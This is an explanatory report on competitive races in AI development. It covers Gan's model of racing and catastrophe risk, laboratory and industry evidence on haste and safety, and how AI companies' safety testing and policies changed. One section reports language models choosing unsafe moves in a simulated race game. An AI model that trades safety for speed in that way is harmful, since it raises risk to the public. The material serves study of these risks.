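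At the end, each of the three companies has a business worth the same amount, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as a single business. The prize is therefore half of the industry's total value. A company that arrives a year before its two rivals, who arrive together, wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the prize and all three businesses.

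Suppose one company considers arriving a month later. The delay would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls. It would also reduce the hazard from the company's own research, which is only a third of the industry's total. If a month's delay by all three companies would remove 6 percentage points of cumulative hazard, a company that delays alone would remove only 2. That is less than the 2.75 percent it would give up, so it doesn't delay. Under a common rule, all three companies would wait and none would lose ground to the others, so each would give up only 0.25 percent, and together they would remove all 6 points.

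The companies therefore hurry for two reasons. They are competing for leadership, and the hazard externality lets each company ignore two thirds of the hazard it creates. Gan removes these two forces one at a time.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
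| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 points, so the contest appears to explain 91 percent of the added risk. If he removes the hazard externality first, the risk drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it by another 27 points, or 39 percent of the added risk. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

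The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in hazard before it will give up a private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize. Neither force alone produces a pace close to the racing pace, so neither can be called the single cause of the race.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

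These figures describe a scenario, not estimates of what real companies will do. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. He assumed the size of the leadership prize and the 50 percent research share, and chose the strength of the contest to match that share.

If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the added risk when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains more than half. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes companies choose the assumed 50 percent share.

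The results also change with the decisiveness of the contest and the number of companies.

| Change to the main scenario | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 15 months | 81% |
| Two companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies | 15 months | 81% |

Making the contest more decisive raises risk by only 6 points, partly because the companies run out of computing power to move into research. They set aside 5 percent for safety and use the rest for capability.

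A more basic limitation is that the companies in Gan's model earn nothing until the takeoff period ends, so revenue from using computing power to serve customers doesn't affect their choices. If it did, a company would have a reason to slow down, because it could earn more now by shifting computing power from research to customers. But slower research might also leave it with a weaker product and cause it to lose those customers. The model therefore cannot show whether temporary profits would ease this race or intensify it.

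### Why publishing everything would end the race

In Gan's model, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. This would remove both forces. Any discovery would help all three companies equally, so research would no longer improve a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also bring forward a shared arrival date and add to a shared hazard, so the company would weigh time saved against danger in the same proportion as the industry as a whole.

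Gan's result requires companies to share the last discovery as well as the earlier ones. Sharing only the earlier ones could intensify the race, as licensing did in Grossman and Shapiro's model, because one company could still win the prize alone.

Gan acknowledges that publication would work less well in practice. If companies published after a delay, each discovery would still bring a temporary lead. They might also keep their most valuable research private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published. The model leaves out this last problem, which might be the most serious for a government.

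### Why one company's restraint achieves less than a common rule

If one company alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Most of this improvement comes from the restrained company's own research. If its rivals didn't react, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent. The rivals remain dangerous because they keep competing with each other and each ignores most of the hazard it creates. The restrained company arrives about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

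A promise by all three companies to go slowly would also fail in this model unless somebody enforced it, because each would gain by speeding up again. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, but it doesn't limit speed, so the companies in Gan's model would still race under it.

Requiring a minimum level of safety research would help, but far less than limiting speed. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, racing companies would raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave less for customers. The risk would fall to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

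A common rule can be useful even if it lasts less than 69 months. If the companies could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best rule would give a 30-month takeoff period and a 47 percent risk. This rule would reduce the risk more than one company could by almost stopping its research.

### When firms come to believe that a decisive prize is near

A race for temporary profits can become a race for one prize just because firms change their beliefs about how much time is left. In Han and colleagues' model, two safe teams that expect 100,000 more rounds have no reason to become unsafe. If they come to believe that only 1,000 rounds remain, each does better by being unsafe, even though the market and the final prize are the same. Han and colleagues suggest that the way people talk about how close advanced AI is could therefore affect the race.

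Even a slight belief in a final prize could make delay much more costly. The firm in the earlier testing example lost $50 million for each week of delay and tested its product for 4.6 weeks. If it now sees a small chance that its next product will win a $1 trillion prize, each percentage point of that chance adds $500 million to the cost of a week's delay. This assumes that its rival has a 5 percent chance each week of winning the prize first, which would be typical if leads lasted about five months.

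| Chance that the next product is decisive | Cost of a week's delay | Testing time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 million | 4.6 weeks | 1% |
| 0.1% | $100 million | 3.2 weeks | 2% |
| 0.5% | $300 million | 1.0 week | 6% |
| 1% | $550 million | none | 10% |

Having a close rival makes the firm especially sensitive to this belief. In a race for temporary profits, a close rival makes each lead worth little, but if the next product might be decisive, that rival could take the whole prize in any week. The table assumes that the firm would keep the prize after an accident. If an accident would destroy the prize, a firm that sees a 1 percent chance that the next product is decisive would test for about 1.2 weeks, still far less than 4.6.

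The same belief undermines cooperation. In Choi and colleagues' example, if firms think there is more than a 59 percent chance that the next product will be the last, threats no longer restrain them, even if they are perfectly patient. A large final prize would probably make cooperation break down sooner, because breaking an agreement would bring a bigger reward.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a shift of this kind in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought a bomb was within reach. American spending on the bomb rose to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944. The United States later carried out the first test even though the physicist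 Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

This fits the idea that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive, but it is weak evidence because the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, and the project's physicists had calculated that ignition was very unlikely.

Beliefs about a race can also be badly wrong. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force thought in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

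A mistaken belief that the end of the race is near could be more dangerous than a correct one, because firms may act on it repeatedly. Suppose the firm in the table believes each new product has a 1 percent chance of being decisive, but none is. It skips testing every time. If failures are independent, it has an 88 percent chance of at least one serious failure over twenty releases, compared with 18 percent for a firm that expects only temporary profits.

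## What do experiments and other industries show?

Each study below tests one part of the claim, such as whether competitors work harder near the finish or whether those who fall behind take more risk. None puts the same people into both kinds of race and lets them trade safety for speed. Most measure effort or quality, which are easier to observe than safety.

### Laboratory races for one prize

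Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's model of a staged race, which predicts that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Tied players did invest more when they were nearer the end. But investment tended to rise with progress in general, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so being tied may have had little effect. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not leave one player racing alone. Zizzo concludes that the evidence gives the theory only limited support.

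Sinda Kassab and Huan Xie studied races without luck in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. Their 94 participants played 470 two-player races to 16 points, for a prize worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy one point for 5 cents, two points for 20 cents, or none. If both players bought points, each received an extra one, which represented learning from a rival's research.

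In equilibrium, tied players buy two points and a player two or more points behind gives up, as in the similar race studied by Fudenberg and colleagues. The distance to the finish does not affect these choices. The table shows how many points people actually bought per round. In long races at least one player started from zero, and in short races at least one started from eight.

| Position | Long races | Short races |
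|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leading | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Following | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order of the three positions fits the theory, and players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. But followers persisted more than the theory predicts. Some were only one point behind, where the theory allows an occasional burst of effort, but the followers' average of nearly one point a round still suggests that falling behind discourages people less than it discourages the firms in the models.

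People also bought more points in the short races, which looks like a sprint, but this result depended on the order of play. Among people who played the long races first, tied players bought 1.63 points a round in the long races and 1.85 in the short ones. Among people who played the short races first, tied players bought about the same number in both. The first group may have learned to compete harder with practice. A difference between races of different lengths is also weaker evidence of a sprint than a rise in effort within one race.

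Being close to the finish may affect cooperation more than it affects effort. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could do their research jointly or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If firms' restraint on safety broke down in the same way, they would cut few corners for a long time and then many near the end of the race.

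### Laboratory races for temporary profits

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) turned the step-by-step race into a game, played mostly by students in Zurich. In each round the leader earned 200 points and the follower nothing. Players who were level earned 100 each in the version without competition, and nothing in the version with full competition. One player at a time could pay for a chance to move up a step, and the cost rose with the square of the probability they chose. A follower got a 30 percent chance free, to represent imitation.

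In the first experiment, 86 people played games with no fixed end. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being the last in the short version and a 10 percent chance in the long one. Aghion and colleagues assigned starting positions at random and analysed only first-round choices. This matters because players who are behind later in a game may differ from those who are ahead. The table gives the approximate chance of success that players bought, first without competition and then with full competition.

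| Starting position | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 22% → 28% | 28% → 38% |
| Behind | 26% → 15% | 30% → 24% |

Fiercer competition made level players invest more and followers invest less, as the theory predicts. It discouraged followers less in long games, where a follower who caught up had time to take the lead. Expecting many more rounds also raised investment in itself, by about 9 percentage points for level players and 6 for followers.

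The differences between groups fit the theory better than the amounts do, so the experiment is a better guide to how incentives change effort than to how much effort people will make. A level player who cared only about the current round would buy roughly a 17 percent chance of success under full competition and an 8 percent chance without it. In the short games, where another round was unlikely, people bought chances of 28 and 22 percent.

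In a second experiment, 118 people played for exactly 50 rounds, and leaders could extend their leads. Full competition cut the share of time that pairs were tied by about 10 percentage points, but it raised the leading player's final technology level from 11.7 steps to 13.5. This supports the fuller version of the step-by-step model, in which competition nearly always speeds up growth, over the simple example in which average effort fell.

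Knowing when the experiment would end changed the followers' behaviour. Followers who were one step behind invested most under full competition in the early rounds, but most without competition in the late rounds. With few rounds left, a follower had little time to move from a tie into the lead, so catching up was worthwhile mainly if tied players earned something immediately. Aghion and colleagues treat this pattern with caution, because chance no longer determined who was behind by the late rounds.

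Neither experiment included a lasting prize, so they are the closest laboratory counterparts to the decaying-rent race. In both, effort was unsteady and depended on the gap. In an experiment by Breitmoser and co-authors (2010) on perpetual races with repeated prizes, however, subjects responded less to the details of the game than the standard equilibrium implies, according to Kassab and Xie. A theory in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, described their behaviour better. Real behaviour in a continuing race may therefore be steadier than the models suggest, because people do not react to every change in their incentives.

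### A race in which players can skip safety

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports one of the few experiments in which participants make a choice about safety. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them completed the task. Each participant represented a company in a technology race against one other player.

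In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

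Choosing Unsafe was risky only for players who won or tied, because only they could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows what some simple strategies earn on average under these rules.

| Own choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
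|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 102 | 97 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The prize dominates these totals, because round payments come to at most 22 units in a race of average length. Like the model by Han and colleagues it is based on, the game combines round payments with a final prize, so it isolates neither kind of race. It is much closer to a race for one prize, but nobody can foresee when it will end, so the game cannot show whether people sprint towards a finish they know about.

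A single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and it carries little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. This may help explain why people responded so weakly to the danger. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the two higher levels, and found no difference. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

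The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This fits the familiar worry that when one company cuts corners, others follow. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the association does not prove that one player's move caused the other's, because each choice depends on the pair's whole history.

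The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. If position made no difference, an association at least that strong would arise by chance 4.8 percent of the time. That figure rose to 11.3 percent when each player's first-round choice was left out of the calculation. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of choosing it again were lower when they were further behind. In a simpler analysis that ignores these distinctions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

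The rules also give players who expect to lose little reason to be safe. A player too far behind to catch up earns 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and faces no setback. A real company in second place, by contrast, could still lose its business in an accident. The setback also hurts only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out harm to the public.

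### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with the records of the 340 people. The shares below cover the first five rounds and combine the three levels of risk.

| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
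| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is closer to a theoretical model's predictions for the game than the human pattern is. In a version of the model that Pham and colleagues reconstructed, 99 percent of choices are unsafe at the lowest maximum risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest.

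Falling behind affected the models differently. In races among three to five copies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is the same mechanical effect as in the human data. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position.

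The wording of the prompt affected the models' choices far more than position did. Changing the described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well models understand such a game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a round changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave, and are mainly a warning against using simulated players in place of people in research on races.

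### Haste in structural biology

Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested that idea on biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each one fits the experimental data. The scores measure how careful the work was, separately from how important the protein is.

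Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race (roughly 11 percent were, compared with 7 percent of the less promising ones). Teams finished their structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

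Promising proteins may also be harder to solve, which could explain their poor scores even if no one raced. But adjusting for complexity barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists. If difficulty explained the poor scores, promising proteins should have scored just as poorly in these groups, but the link between promise and poor scores was weaker there.

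They also ran a survey experiment across several sciences that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought competition was intense said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey measured only intentions, but together with the archive data it is strong evidence that competition causes some of the carelessness.

Other scientists bear much of the cost. Later teams eventually make up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a whole new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, though the estimate rises or falls with the assumed price of an experiment.

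Each of these contests has one winner, but the losers still get part of the reward. Hill and Stein (2023) find in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that losers are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners get more attention. Scientists then move on to other proteins and races. They usually cannot see how far a rival has got, so they have no visible finish to sprint towards. This makes structural biology the best available evidence for steady corner-cutting in repeated contests over modest rewards. However, the rewards are credit and careers, which do not shrink as a rival's next release approaches, and a poor-quality protein structure is not dangerous in the way that an untested product can be.

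### Software patches and disk drives

Speed and safety do not always conflict. When somebody finds a security flaw in software already in use, customers are safer the sooner the company fixes it. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that each appeared in several companies' products. The number of affected companies varied from flaw to flaw, so the researchers could estimate how other companies influenced the time a vendor took to release a fix.

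Researchers found that how quickly a vendor patched a flaw was influenced by rivals in the same market and by companies in other markets whose products had the same flaw. Companies in other markets don't take customers from the vendor, so they must matter for some other reason. Any company's patch may alert attackers to the flaw while other companies' products still have it. If so, slower companies are under pressure from this shared danger as well as from competition for sales.

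But more competition does not always mean quicker repairs. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined web browsers, which are free to users and earn money through advertising. It found that, for flaws patched between 2007 and 2016, companies responded faster when the market was more concentrated, although this advantage shrank if a company was too dominant. Both studies concern repairs after release, so they do not show whether competition leads companies to test less beforehand, which is the main concern about AI.

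*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that in the disk-drive industry, where leads were temporary, firms trailing the leader innovated more, as in Reinganum's model of successive patents. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods with many new entrants, when firms had less reason to watch a particular rival.

Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated a model of the same industry for 1981 to 1998 to find out why established firms adopted new kinds of drive later than entrants did. Established firms had lower costs and good reasons to move first, but the replacement effect accounts for at least 51 percent of the delay.

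The laboratory races for one prize gave a different result. Followers worked least in one experiment and about as hard as leaders in the other. The kind of race may explain the difference. Leaders in those experiments had no existing product to protect, and followers could win only one prize. In the disk-drive business, a follower that succeeded could take customers from every firm ahead of it. Neither disk-drive study measured how reliable the drives were.

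### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Some of the most direct evidence that a deadline can affect safety comes from a regulator. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to accept deadlines for reviewing new drugs, under an arrangement in which drug companies helped fund its work. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that from 1997 the agency had 10 months to review a standard application and six to review a priority one.

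Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They used approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, which let them compare the years before and after the deadlines began. The agency approved many drugs just before the deadline, as the Harvard News Office (2008) reported. Of the drugs it approved near a deadline, 14 percent later had safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others.

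The FDA disputed the result, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It said its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's, and its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, denied that it would approve a drug before it was ready.

Carpenter then redid the analysis and published his data. He admitted that the original had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said that the FDA had overlooked many such warnings too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the rate of safety problems among 226 other drugs rose to 5 percent in the new analysis, but the link between late approvals and safety problems remained.

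The deadline may not have caused those problems. Reviewers take longer on drugs with ambiguous evidence, so those drugs are more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. They may also be more likely to cause problems later, however long the review takes. A cluster of approvals just before the deadline suggests that it hurried some decisions, but does not show that those were the bad decisions.

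The FDA evidence is about deadlines rather than races, because the agency had no rival and no prize to win. Each application also brought a new deadline. In a race, the closest parallel is the soft deadline that a rival's expected launch creates. If deadlines alone can reduce care, a race for temporary profits may include many short periods of rushed work.

### Do people who fall behind gamble?

Weightlifting is unusually good for studying risk because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so researchers can separate the risk an athlete chose from the result. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that competitors just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, puts the peak in risk-taking at sixth place. Athletes ranked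 lower made safer attempts. Those near the top tended to lift less well than expected.

This only partly fits Liu's model, in which a follower gambles until it quits. Lifters near the bottom were still competing but played safe. They may have given up on a medal and preferred to secure a respectable result, which would be a kind of quitting.

Another study of professionals found no such pattern. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examines teams that met in two stages. Theory predicts that the side that is behind will take more risks in the second stage because it has "nothing to lose." The data did not support this prediction, and they showed no sign that leaders gained from their early success or sabotaged their opponents.

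Laboratory contests tend to support the first result. In their review of earlier experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win and when the contest is closer to winner-takes-all, though the effect varies with the rules and the people involved. In all these contests, the gamble endangers only the person who takes it, so the results do not show how readily people would endanger bystanders.

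### How well does the evidence support each pattern?

| Pattern | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level competitors work harder when rivalry is fiercer | Good | Aghion and colleagues assigned both rivalry and position at random |
| Competition makes work hastier and less careful | Good in science, mixed in software | Hill and Stein have several checks that agree, but Jo finds faster repairs in concentrated markets |
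| Competitors copy each other's unsafe choices | Moderate | The association is strong, but only one experiment with people tested it |
| Competitors who are behind take more risk | Mixed | Weightlifters near the lead did, professional teams did not, and the result on safety is fragile |
| Effort rises near the finish of a race for one prize | Weak | Zizzo found a rise without a clear cause, and practice may explain the one in Kassab and Xie |
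| Safety falls near a finish | Moderate for deadlines, untested for races | The drug result survived a re-analysis, but the FDA had no rival |
| Temporary profits produce steady corner-cutting | Untested | Structural biology is the nearest case, and its rewards are different |

The evidence that competition reduces care is better than the evidence about when it does, and the claim being tested is mostly about timing. The safety game would need only modest changes to test this claim directly. One group could play for round payments alone and another for the final prize alone, with the same average earnings in both groups. Half of each group could be told in advance which round would be the last.

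## Which race are AI companies running, and how has their safety work changed?

So far, AI companies look like they are in a race for temporary profits. The best model changes every few months, and its maker rarely stays ahead for long. But a race for one prize can look the same until somebody wins it, so short leads in the past do not rule out a decisive lead later.

### How long does the best model stay best?

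The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

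Anthropic's lead in November 2026 lasted about a week. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Other developers are only a little further behind. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, so these models limit what a company can charge for the same ability. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in an analysis the previous October. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

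| Lead or lag | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's lead | About a year |
| o1's lead | Just over 3 months |
| Median lead since February 2024 | About 7 weeks |
| Fable 5.2's lead before a near tie | About a week |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months |

The figures for single models exaggerate the turnover between companies, because a company's new model can take the lead from its own earlier one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024 and o1 beat it in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record at the end of March 2025. OpenAI had therefore led for more than six months, although each of its models had led for less than four months.

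Some changes in the lead may also be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later with 147.1. Their 90 percent confidence intervals overlap, so we can't be certain from the index that o3 was better.

Even so, a seven-week lead is worth little by itself. The lead that earned $5 billion a year in the earlier example would be worth about $0.7 billion if a rival took it after an average of seven weeks.

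### Do prices fall and customers leave?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cost of running a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. A company can therefore make large profits only on abilities that its rivals don't yet offer.

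Customers switch suppliers more slowly than prices change. In a mid-2025 survey of business users by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, only 11 percent had switched supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Yet Menlo Ventures also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 to 25 percent since the end of 2023, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 32 percent. In a fast-growing market, a company can keep most of its customers and still lose share if new business goes to a rival.

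This makes the rent from a lead outlast the lead, as PitchBook suggested, but it doesn't make the rent permanent. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the future of the model market very uncertain. One open question is how many customers will settle for cheap models that are good enough. If most do, even a company with a clear technical lead may earn little from it.

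### Why a lead might still last

The main reason to expect a decisive lead is that AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Research has probably sped up by less than that, because code is only one input and experiments still take time and computing power.

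Gan's takeoff model shows how faster research could affect a small lead. The table measures capability from 0 percent at the start of the 18-month takeoff period to 100 percent at its end, when AI surpasses human scientists. It applies Gan's equations to a second company that has the same computing power and follows the same path three months behind.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
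|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 9 | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| 15 | 49% | 29% | 20 points |
| 18 | 100% | 49% | 51 points |

The follower is never more than three months behind, but it has covered only half the distance when the leader finishes. It will still finish three months later unless the leader stops it first. Faster research therefore doesn't make a temporary lead permanent without a further step, such as using the stronger system to take the follower's customers or get the computing power the follower needs.

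Ordinary economics could also make a lead last. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition between the leading AI companies but expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. Training a model costs a lot but serving another customer costs little, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. They warn that one supplier could come to dominate the market. The user data and switching costs that Choi and colleagues point to would also favour concentration. CNAS finds that the markets for models and for the chips and data centres behind them are fairly concentrated, and thinks deals between the large companies could concentrate them further.

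None of this has yet given any company a lasting lead in models. But the index covers only released models, so a company that keeps its best system for its own research could be further ahead than its products suggest.

### What the companies' leaders expect

Several AI leaders think that the period in the table is close or has begun. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that the current generation of AI might be only one to two years from building the next one autonomously. By September he thought this was starting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that progress had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A petition by AI company employees, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces, also states that the leading companies believe they could be close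 to automating AI research.

These predictions are about speed and danger, not whether the first company to automate research will keep the market. Amodei's fear of a decisive lead is mostly about countries. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

The companies' valuations don't show which race they expect to be in either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $2 trillion is the present value of $200 billion a year forever. A company with a lasting monopoly might earn that much, but so might one of several companies that take turns leading an enormous market.

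### Safety work from 2023 to early 2026

In the earliest records, AI companies tested their models at length and made firm promises about safety. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which set out what the company would test for and how much risk it would accept in a model it released.

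Testing times then fell. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. By April 2025 some tests took only days, according to an account relayed by City AM.

Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, around the time o3 broke its record. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a safety report in August. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but outsiders can't check a company's work until it publishes the report.

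Anthropic and OpenAI also have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards in response to rivals. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause for when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

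The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little if a rival is already creating the danger. But if several companies have such a clause, a lapse by one allows all the others to follow. People in the safety experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han behaved similarly without any written policy. The clauses permit weaker safeguards but are not evidence that either company has used them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally and promising instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Time magazine reported that the company would still delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. This makes its caution depend on its lead over its rivals. A leader risks less by waiting, but Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is level with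 its rivals or behind them.

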